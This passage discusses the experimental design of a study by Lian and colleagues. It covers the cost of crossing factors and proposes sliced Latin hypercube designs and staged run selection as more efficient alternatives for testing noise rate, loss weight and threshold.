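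Testing more factors would require a design that uses runs more efficiently. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that crossing produces many runs, that fitting the model can take several hours, and that their method of choosing class shares may become hard to compute with 100 classes. They suggest a sliced Latin hypercube, which divides one well-spread design into smaller parts that are also well spread, so that each dataset or detector gets different settings. They also suggest choosing runs in stages, using the model fitted to earlier results to decide what to test next. In their experiment, this could have meant replacing some of the five repeats with new combinations of noise rate, loss weight and threshold.
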